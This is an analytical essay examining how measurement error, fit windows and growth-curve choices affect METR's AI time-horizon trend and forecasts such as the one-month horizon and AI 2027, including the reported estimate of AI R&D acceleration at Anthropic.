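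The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time is unlikely to stay so high for long jobs. In all four comparisons, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. This looks like a roughly fixed amount of time spent learning the code, which may also explain the fast trend on SWE-bench Verified. However, four comparisons, one of them with an unfinished fix, can't establish this, and a larger job might require learning more code.

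### Which errors change the doubling time

Let t be a task's measured length and T its correct length. If every measured length is wrong by the same factor c, then T = c × t, and a model's corrected horizon is c × h. In logarithms,

ln(c × h) = ln c + ln h

Every point on the trend moves up or down by ln c, and the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with task length behaves differently. Suppose that T = c × t^k. The corrected horizon H is then c × h^k, and

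ln H = ln c + k × ln h

The slope of the trend is multiplied by k, so the doubling time is divided by k. If k is 0.9, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 7.8 months.

Researchers cannot detect such an error from the models' results. METR's success-rate curve sets the log-odds of success equal to β × (ln h − ln t), which equals (β/k) × (ln H − ln T). A logistic curve therefore fits the corrected lengths exactly as well as the original ones, with a slope of β/k instead of β. Only better data on how long the tasks take people can show whether k differs from 1.

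How much a given error changes the trend's slope depends on the range of horizons. In the 2025 paper, horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold range. Since 3,300^0.1 is about 2.2, a k of 0.9 means that METR overstated lengths near o3's horizon 2.2 times as much as lengths near GPT-2's. On the newer suite, horizons since 2023 run from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a 91-fold range. An error of the same size would change the slope more on this suite because the range contains fewer doublings.

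| Error in the longest lengths, relative to the shortest | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times too long | 8.1 months | 173 days |
| Twice too long | 7.7 | 155 |
| None | 7.0 | 131 |
| Half the correct length | 6.4 | 113 |
| A third of the correct length | 6.2 | 105 |

Kwa defended METR's small number of baselines by arguing that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error correlated with length would not affect the doubling time much. This argument is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for the trend since 2023, which forecasters now use more. If the task lengths near Opus 4.5's horizon are double the true values and those near GPT-4's are correct, the trend since 2023 reaches a horizon of one working month 2.5 years after Opus 4.5 instead of 1.8.

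### Random errors in the times

In METR's note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry estimated how noisy the task lengths are. Barry compared different people's successful attempts at the same task and found that 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three of the typical time for people like those METR hired. For tasks that had both an earlier estimate and later measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Estimates can be checked this way only for tasks that somebody finished, so those for the hardest tasks may be worse.

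Barry's standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale, are 0.78 for a single attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n attempts divides the 0.78 by √n, so with three successful attempts it falls to 0.45, and 80% of the averages lie within a factor of 1.8 of the true length.

Random errors of this kind bias estimates of time horizons. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths, so models that complete them get credit for longer work than they did, which raises the strongest models' 50% horizons. Other tasks are much longer than recorded, and models that fail them look unreliable at short work, which lowers 80% horizons.

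As a simple correction, Barry first capped every task length at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and those of older models changed less. Some horizons still exceeded eight hours, so large overestimates of a few long tasks do not explain horizons that long.

Barry used a second method, simulation-extrapolation, which adds more noise to the data, measures how the result changes, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the result without noise.

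1. Multiply each task's length by a random factor. At noise level λ, the variance of the factor's logarithm is λ × 0.78²/n for a task with n successful attempts and λ × 1.05² for an estimated length. The very short tasks stay as they are.
2. Refit the model's time horizon, using 200 such data sets at each noise level.
3. Divide the new horizons by the published one and fit the curve exp(b × λ) to the ratios.
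4. Set λ to −1, which gives a corrected horizon of h × exp(−b).

The real data already contain some noise. A λ of 1 adds the same amount again, and a λ of −1 removes the original noise. For Opus 4.6, removing it lowered the standard curve's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or by 36%. That implies a b of about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon by about 56%.

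Barry concluded that the correction could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. This estimate is very uncertain because the method extrapolates to a noise level that nobody can observe. Adding a second dose of noise increased the horizon by 0–150%, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

The correction also brought the horizon estimates from different success-rate curves closer together. Across four versions of the curve, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon ranged from about 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction and from 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it. The estimate from the version with one slope for all models changed by only 6%. That version had also predicted held-out results best, which is a further reason to prefer it.

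Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would lower only the most recent part of the trend and make recent progress look somewhat slower. Kwa and colleagues had found that random errors in human times barely changed their forecast, but their strongest model was still far from the longest tasks in the suite.

### Failed attempts and stronger baseliners

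On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis of how uncertainty in human task times affects the doubling time. It accounted for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and task lengths that METR had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons were less stable. Uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. If this uncertainty is independent of the sampling error, it adds about 30% to the variance, since 1.14² is 1.30. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is close to Barry's figure for one standard deviation between attempts, a factor of 2.2.

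A 2.3-fold shift is 1.2 doublings. If it applies equally to all models, it moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about five months at 131 days per doubling.

Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, finishing it would have taken them more than five hours. Suppose two other people finish the same task in two and three hours. METR's method uses only the successful attempts, so it gives a length of 2.4 hours. Even if the third person had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be 3.1 hours, so the correct length is more than 3.1 hours.

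METR blames many of these failures on its pay scheme, and thinks this is also why the contractors' own 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, even though they were paid for up to eight. But long tasks have the most failures, so Kwa and colleagues warned that leaving out failed attempts may make progress look slower than it is. This effect on the trend seems small. Even if the 28% rise applied to the first GPT-4 and the 47% rise to Opus 4.5, the doubling time since 2023 would fall only from 131 days to 127.

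Stronger engineers may have worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. METR might have given them those tasks, or they might have been the only ones to finish. The lengths of easy tasks would then come from average engineers and those of hard tasks from strong ones. METR's data would understate how long an average engineer needs for the hard tasks, so horizons would be growing faster than measured. If the people who set the longest task lengths were twice as fast as those who set the shortest, the true doubling time since 2023 would be about 113 days.

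The bias could also run the other way for the shortest tasks, which METR's own employees timed. If they are faster than the contractors, these tasks would look too short. An analyst who knew who attempted which task could check this by separating each person's speed from the task's length. ErnestScribbler asked METR for that data.

### A small sample from one network

Nathan Witkin considers the human times the benchmark's worst weakness because they make up the chart's whole vertical axis. According to Witkin, 140 engineers made 563 attempts for HCAST, about four each, and METR found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 97 HCAST tasks in METR's suite had 286 successful attempts, many by the same people. That is about three per task, and probably fewer on the hard ones. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from three people in one social network to software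 engineers as a whole, and that social scientists have sampling standards to prevent this.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded them for taking longer in a study meant to measure how long tasks take. In a discussion on Transformer, which published the essay, one reader objected that the chart clearly contains some information and that critics should predict specifically where it will fail. Witkin replied that the chart should not change anyone's views at all. In Witkin's view, it may show that AI is getting better at software engineering, but everyone already knew that, and the data are too noisy to show how fast.

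METR's bonuses weaken the objection that hourly pay encourages people to work slowly. According to Witkin, people who succeeded at a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took, and the fastest person earned a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. If the rate is $75 and the average is four hours, someone who stretches the task to six hours earns $450 in wages and a $150 bonus, while someone who finishes first in two hours earns $150 in wages and $450 in bonuses. Both receive $600, but the faster person has four more hours for other paid tasks. Working slowly pays only for people who don't expect to be the fastest and have nothing else to work on.

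Witkin is right that three acquaintances of METR's staff cannot represent all software engineers. METR replies that they don't need to. The paper's main result was the growth rate, and consistent timing matters most for measuring that. If everyone METR hired was unusually fast, or worked slowly to earn more, all the task lengths are wrong by a similar factor and the doubling time is unaffected. The random error from having only three attempts per task is also modest when averaged over many tasks.

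Witkin's claim that the data cannot show how fast AI is improving is therefore too strong. The true doubling time since 2019 would be twice the published one only if k were 0.5, which means METR would have had to overstate task lengths near o3's horizon 57 times as much as those near GPT-2's. None of the recruitment or pay problems Witkin describes would cause an error nearly that large. For the trend since 2023, a discrepancy of almost tenfold would be enough. That is still more than twice the factor of four within which most of METR's estimates fell, and nearly all the estimates for long tasks would have to be wrong in the same direction.

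The reader on Transformer usefully suggested testing Witkin's view that people recruited and paid differently would finish METR's tasks faster. The study would need to time the new group on both short and long tasks, because the doubling time would change only if the proportional speedup differed between them.

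## Refitting the trend with other start dates, models and growth curves

Once every model has a time horizon, a forecaster still has to choose which horizons to fit and which type of curve to use. Changing the start date or curve takes a few lines of code and no new tests, but it can move the forecast further than METR's change of task suite did.

### Three start dates

METR reported doubling times for three fit windows on both of its suites. The dates in the last column come from extending each new-suite trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

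| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | One-month horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | February 2027 |

The figure of 196.5 days still includes the old estimates for models from before 2023.

A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times Opus 4.5's horizon. Reaching it takes 4.97 doublings (log₂ 31.3), or 976, 650 or 440 days at the three rates. The corresponding annual growth factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 are even further apart.

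Changing the window on the new suite therefore moves the date by 17 months. Changing the suite moves it by about one to six months if the window stays fixed and the forecast starts from Opus 4.5's horizon on each suite.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month horizon between May 2027 and February 2028. This interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of start date. The doubling times for the other two windows both lie outside it, although all three fits use the same recent models. METR published no interval for the fits since 2024.

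### How little a short window can show

A short window contains fewer models and covers less time, and both make its slope less certain. Suppose n models come out at even intervals over L years and their horizons scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of σ doublings. The standard error of the slope, in doublings per year, is

(σ/L) × √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

Suppose σ is half a doubling and the measured slope is 2.8 doublings a year, which is METR's rate since 2023. With 12 models over three years, the standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval is 2.5 to 3.1 doublings a year. With four models over one year, the standard error is 0.67 and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 5.7, so the data could not establish that horizons were growing. Both intervals account for having to estimate σ from the same points.

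In METR's table, four models set records on the new suite in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. An exponential trend fitted to their time horizons gives a doubling time of about 120 days. This falls to 95 days if Opus 4.5 is left out and rises to 158 days if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is left out instead.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, the average of three months for 2025 alone and four months for 2024 and 2025 together. METR's estimates suggest the reverse, about four months for 2025 alone and three for the two years together. So the trend gets steeper when the window starts in 2024 instead of 2023, then shallower when it starts in 2025.

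The 89-day doubling time may be this short partly because of the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability is enough to carry a model across that range. Leading models crossed it in 2024. GPT-4o, from May of that year, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite, while every record-setting model of 2025 has one of an hour or more. A window that opens in 2024 includes all of this range and little of the slower progress before it. There are too few 2025 models to establish whether this shortened the doubling time.

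A single new model can also seem to change the pace, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in February 2026. But Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its 50% horizon was only slightly above the trend line and well inside its confidence interval. Its 80% horizon was about on the line.

### A real change that may not last

Long windows can instead hide a change in pace. If progress did speed up in 2024, a line that starts in 2019 averages the old pace with the new one and so underestimates the current pace. Adding more early models would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

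A forecaster also has to decide whether a faster pace will continue. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that progress sped up but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. On this view, developers were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and they cannot keep doing so once that share is large. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as if they doubled every seven months.

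Whether the faster pace lasts matters more for distant forecasts than for near ones. If horizons double every 89 days for one year after Opus 4.5 and every 196.5 days from then on, they reach one month in May 2027, three months later than if the fast pace had continued. A horizon of 125 working years, a threshold that some forecasts use for fully automated coding, is 15.5 doublings beyond Opus 4.5. It arrives in August 2029 if the fast pace continues and in January 2033 if it lasts one year. Knowing the current pace is therefore enough to forecast the one-month threshold, but for the 125-year threshold the reason for the speed-up matters more than its size.

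### Testing for a bend in the line

Analysts often see a bend in a chart and then test whether the slopes before and after it differ. The usual test assumes that they chose the date of the bend without looking at the data. If they chose it because the bend was most visible there, the test will too often find a difference where none exists.

Suppose progress has been perfectly steady and an analyst tests a dozen possible dates for a bend in the trend. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the dozen might be equivalent to four independent tests. The chance that at least one finds a bend at the 5% level is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An analyst who runs only the most promising test has the same error rate, because picking that date from the chart already involves comparing all 12.

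Simulation can correct for this, in the same way as White's reality check corrects for testing many trading models.

1. Fit one straight line to the whole series and measure how widely the points scatter around it.
2. Simulate thousands of series with that line, that scatter and the real release dates, so that none has a true bend.
3. In each simulated series, test every date that the analyst would have considered, and keep the largest result.
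4. Count how often this largest result exceeds the largest one from the real series. That share is the corrected p-value.

The simulation also has to reproduce any tendency for models released close together to fall on the same side of the trend line. Successive models from one developer often share strengths, and a run of good ones can look like a bend in the trend.

A start date chosen for reasons outside the data needs no such correction. One natural candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the first of them, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and METR's window had already opened in January of that year. A forecaster who knows the history can also find a plausible event near almost any bend in the trend, so an outside reason is convincing only if someone named it before seeing the results.

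### Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked which curves would have best predicted the capabilities of later models. It used four measures: METR's horizons, its own Epoch Capabilities Index, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of the series and recorded each curve's error in predicting later models. It repeated this with one more observation added to the early part each time, until it had used all the data. Before comparing the curves, it chose error over the next six months as its main criterion. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

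The split version performed best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Several accelerating curves came close to the split version on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up, but it could not give a precise growth rate.

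Judging curves by how well they predict later data helps rule out those that fit only the earlier points, but it doesn't fully protect against hindsight in choosing which curves to test. The test on METR's data begins in January 2024, when no forecaster would have thought of fitting separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch AI itself notes that the two groups are not cleanly distinct, because developers made several related changes within a few months. Still, other accelerating curves that don't separate the models this way also predicted well, so it is hard to dismiss the speed-up as a result of how the models were labelled.

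Epoch AI also varied which models it included. One version used only models that had set a record, another used all main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily series of the best available score. The broad conclusions held in all four.

The check is useful because METR's headline trend uses only leading models, and a model can lead partly by luck. Suppose each measured horizon has a random error of half a doubling. Among two equally good models, the highest measured horizon will on average be 0.28 doublings too high, and among ten it will be 0.77 too high. If the number of close competitors grew from two to ten during the fit window, the record would rise by about half a doubling even if the models did not improve, which is two months of apparent progress at 131 days per doubling.

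### Four curves through the same points

Any trend extended decades beyond the data depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. Jonas Moss showed this with METR's newer results in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. His Bayesian model estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, with ability following one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in time horizons. The quadratic accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off.

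Moss compared them by how well each predicts individual results left out of the fit. On the usual scale for this, which adds up log-probabilities over all the results, the four differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. They gave these average dates for the 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
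| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that reach both thresholds differ by up to ten months on when the time horizon reaches one month, and by up to 31 months on when it reaches 125 years. The saturating curve fits the past data as well as the others do but almost never reaches either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a finite date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from the range he had assumed before seeing any data, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

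A straight line can fit the existing data well and still be far wrong about the distant future. Suppose the base-2 logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic with a curvature term of 0.3t², where t is in years from the middle of the data. The new suite's trend since 2023 covers about 2.7 years. Over that period, the best-fitting straight line differs from the quadratic by at most 0.36 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, which is easy to mistake for noise. Five years after the last data point, the two differ by 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000.

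Kwa replied for METR that Moss had left out useful evidence. METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa thought the sharper curves would fit those early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period.

Moss then refitted the four curves to the old and new results together. They became even harder to tell apart, and their scores differed by at most about three points. So the early data did not rule out the alternatives, which Kwa had expected them to do. The combined results also have a visible kink, which none of the four follows well because each is a single smooth curve. Moss thought a line with a break around the release of o1 looked better by eye, but he did not fit one because the computation took too long. He also doubted that models from 2019 help much in forecasting the 2030s.

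Kwa's point still has some force. A curve fitted to seven years of progress is more constrained than one fitted to three. But the added constraint helps only if the early and late models belong to the same process, and the kink is evidence that they do not.

### One parameter and two decades

Some forecasts of automated AI research rely on this kind of long extrapolation. According to Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has extended METR's 80% horizon to thresholds between about three and 125 years. An important assumption in these forecasts is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before.

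A simplified model isolates that assumption. Let the first doubling after Opus 4.5 take T = 131 days, and let each later one take r times as long as the one before it. After n doublings, the elapsed time is

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply T × n if r is 1. Using the 50% horizon, a month is 4.97 doublings away and 125 years is 15.5.

| r | Meaning | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Each doubling is 10% faster | May 2027 | October 2028 |
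| 0.95 | 5% faster | July 2027 | November 2029 |
| 1.00 | Steady exponential growth | September 2027 | June 2031 |
| 1.05 | 5% slower | November 2027 | January 2034 |
| 1.10 | 10% slower | January 2028 | January 2038 |
| 1.18 | 18% slower | June 2028 | late 2049 |

All six versions give the same date for the next doubling. Their dates for the one-month horizon fall within 13 months of each other, but their dates for the 125-year horizon range from 2028 to almost 2050. When r is below 1, the total time for all future doublings cannot exceed T/(1 − r). At r = 0.90 that limit is 1,310 days, so the model implies an infinite horizon in June 2029.

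Past data only partly constrain r. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times on the new suite. If r had been 1.18, the last of those doublings would have taken more than twice as long as the first, and METR's results show nothing like that. Moss's power-law fit, which allowed for a slowdown, also found no support for one. A forecaster who chooses an r above 1 is therefore predicting a change in the trend. *METR Time Horizons* gives one reason to expect such a change: continuing to scale up compute after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. An r of 0.90 is harder to rule out, because if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the effect would be difficult to see in such a short, noisy series.

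### Many benchmarks in one index

Time horizons come from one suite. A pooled index combines results from many benchmarks, so it can continue after models have mastered any one of them. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, known as its discrimination. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With α equal to 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

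The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that an earlier version scored GPT-5 at 2.7.

Pooling adds further choices, such as which benchmarks to include and how strongly to pull their slopes towards a common value. The evidence is also sparse, because most of the roughly 200 models Lewis counts were tested on only a minority of the roughly 50 benchmarks.

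### Unreleased models and a doubling of pace

An influential 2026 estimate of acceleration is based on Anthropic's own version of this index. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which draws on METR staff's work with the company's internal data from August to October, estimates that index scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes this as two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

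Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own estimate is higher because it added newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October 2026.

The added models matter for more than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, raised the possibility that the model was unusually large and that progress would return to a slower pace with later models.

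A one-off jump in capability can easily look like acceleration. If a jump of size J occurs halfway through a period of length L, a straight line fitted to that period is steeper than the true trend by 1.5 × J/L. For example, a jump worth seven months of normal progress, in the middle of an otherwise normal year, would make the fitted line for that year about 1.9 times as steep as usual.

Models released after the jump can distinguish between the two explanations. If progress had returned to its old pace, adding these models to the fit would have lowered the slope. The estimate rose instead, which supports a lasting change of pace, or at least a further gain after Mythos Preview. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

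An analyst can also bias a trend by dating internal models from the end of training but earlier models from their public release. Suppose Anthropic would have released its newest model six weeks after finishing it. Using the earlier date counts the same gain over 12 months instead of 13.5, which raises the measured pace by 12%, enough to turn 1.7 into 1.9. Dating every model by the same event would prevent this bias.

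The range across methods is wider than the confidence interval. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analysis choices gave METR ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores understated how fast Anthropic was improving, the ratio of 1.9 is too high because its denominator, the earlier rate of improvement, is too small.

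Allowing for this uncertainty, METR judged overall that the acceleration was around two-fold and said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It also relied on other internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check what was removed, although they can refit the time-horizon trend with any start date.

### Is there a scale with equal steps?

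All these comparisons of pace assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal improvements. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A thermometer has it, because going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as going from 2°C to 3°C. A benchmark score usually shows which of two models is better, but a rise from 20% to 30% may represent a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 70% to 80%.

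The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. For any measure that has risen steadily over time, relabelling each level with the date on which the trend reached it turns the curve into a straight line. Other scales make the same trend accelerate or slow down, so whether AI progress is exponential depends partly on the choice of scale.

In METR's own data, as Goel noted, each further task that a model solves multiplies its horizon by a similar factor. Lewis finds that the horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points of the suite completed, so the same progress is exponential in hours and roughly linear in score. Treating hours as literal units of capability leads to the odd conclusion that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with horizons of 293 and 719 minutes on METR's later figures, exceeded all the progress in AI before it.

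Lewis suspects that the trend is exponential because the time people need tends to rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady gains in a model's ability would then appear as exponential growth in the time people need for the tasks it can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on an assumed curve. Its formula assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shape, apart from shifting and stretching, and this assumption determines the size of each step on the index. In a comparison that Lewis cites, replacing the S-shape with straight segments gave about as good a fit (R² values of 0.868 and 0.864), so benchmark scores alone cannot show which shape is right.

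Lewis extends the argument to the apparent speed-up in 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are trained for. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. The index and METR's series might therefore bend at the same time because the tests behind both changed, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation of a speed-up. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a lower slope, shows no bend. Lewis is right to call this evidence far from conclusive, because the index is designed to adjust for differences in slope and may have done so correctly.

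The best reply is that forecasting a date does not require a scale with equal steps. Whether a model can complete half of all month-long tasks does not depend on how anyone labels the axis. A forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress has been regular enough to extend, and can test the scale by predicting later models' results, as Epoch AI did. Hours also have a practical meaning that index points lack, because employers pay for work by the hour. Lewis grants that a model able to do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as productive. But he objects that the link is loose in practice, because METR's studies found effects on software engineers' speed of between −20% and +20% while horizons rose from about one hour to five.

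This reply works well for near thresholds. A straight line in log horizon and a gentle curve on another scale give similar dates for the next few doublings, and results from new models soon show which was closer. The reply is much weaker for a 125-year horizon, because no past prediction has tested any scale that far out.

It also does little to make a ratio such as METR's 1.9 more reliable. Anthropic's newest models score higher than any of its models had before October 2025, so "two years of progress in one" assumes that an index point represents the same improvement above that earlier maximum as below it. The ratio would be 1.4 if each point above it represented only three-quarters as much improvement, and 2.5 if each represented a third more.

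## Checking forecasts against later models and real work

If a forecaster writes down a specification in April 2025 and METR measures a new model in February 2026, the forecaster could not have chosen the specification to fit that result. A miss therefore counts against the specification, however many alternatives the forecaster tried.

Testing a forecast against later models protects against hindsight only in the choices the forecaster fixed in advance. The forecast "Horizons double every seven months", for example, doesn't specify the starting model, the task suite or the success threshold. Whoever scores it later has to choose them after seeing the results.

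### Twelve hours or 49

OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at about 110 minutes. For November 2026, 19 months later, doubling times of seven and four months give

110 × 2^(19/7) ≈ 720 minutes, or 12 hours

110 × 2^(19/4) ≈ 2,960 minutes, or 49 hours

Seven months is METR's long-run rate, and four months is close to what METR gets from models released since 2023 or 2024.

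The predictions differ four-fold, but METR's 228-task suite cannot show which is closest, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues measured late-2026 models on a revised suite with more open-ended tasks, so a time horizon from that suite would be a different quantity from the one forecast. The last usable reading is for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. METR added no newer model to its chart between May and September, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

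Models released up to April 2026 still allow a test. The table rounds release dates to whole months.

| Model | Released | 7-month forecast | 4-month forecast | Measured, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6.0 | 14.7 | 16 or more |

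The measurements for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even so, the four-month forecast was more accurate for every model. In the seven-month forecast, horizons reached 12 hours in November 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached that length nine months earlier.

### How the starting model and the suite change the verdict

The case against the seven-month rate depends on where the forecast starts. Lee reported that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The forecast from o3 is 4.9 hours, at the very bottom of that interval. Starting instead from the 121 minutes that METR measured for o3 on the newer suite raises the forecast to 5.4 hours, which is inside the interval.

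Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1, released in December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes, using a doubling time of 218 days. This extrapolation gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of only 2.5 hours, half the lower limit of METR's interval for that model. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of METR's 2025 interval for doubling time, gives only 3.9 hours.

So a forecast with nearly the same doubling time barely passes from one starting model and clearly fails from the other, because o3 was already well above the line. Extending o1's 39 minutes to o3's release date gives just under an hour, and o3 had almost twice that. A forecast that starts from o3 therefore already includes the speed-up of early 2025. Starting from the fitted line avoids choosing a model, but it ignores any evidence from the newest models that the pace has changed.

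Changing the task suite can shift the measured trend just as much. In August 2025, the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's time horizons as 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. The models were released 113 days apart, so these figures imply a doubling time of 197 days. Anyone checking the long-run trend then would have concluded that it was holding. On the newer suite, the same models have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 137 days.

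Nobody could have fitted an April forecast to GPT-5, which had not been released, but METR changed how it measures time horizons after GPT-5 came out. METR notes that its new estimates mostly lie inside the old intervals. That is reassuring about each horizon, but the growth between two horizons can change a great deal even if both stay inside wide intervals.

### Forecasts from 2025 and how they fared

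Extrapolating the long-run trend from o1, METR forecasts that models will reach a one-month time horizon in late 2029. That date can't be tested yet, but leading models have been ahead of the trend at every check so far.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It used the 80% horizon and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. A commenter in the forum thread read its accelerating line as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 27 minutes in November. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's at four hours, so models reached that level about four months late. Part of the jump from 27 minutes came from METR's new suite and its correction, which raised 80% horizons.

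Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this estimate to about 75%.

A forecast's grade also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction put progress at between 58% and 66% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the averages over individual predictions a worse guide. AI 2027 has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Simply stretching the scenario's dates to match the measured pace would move the end of that process to late 2029 at 58% and to mid-2028 at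 84%, a difference of about 17 months.

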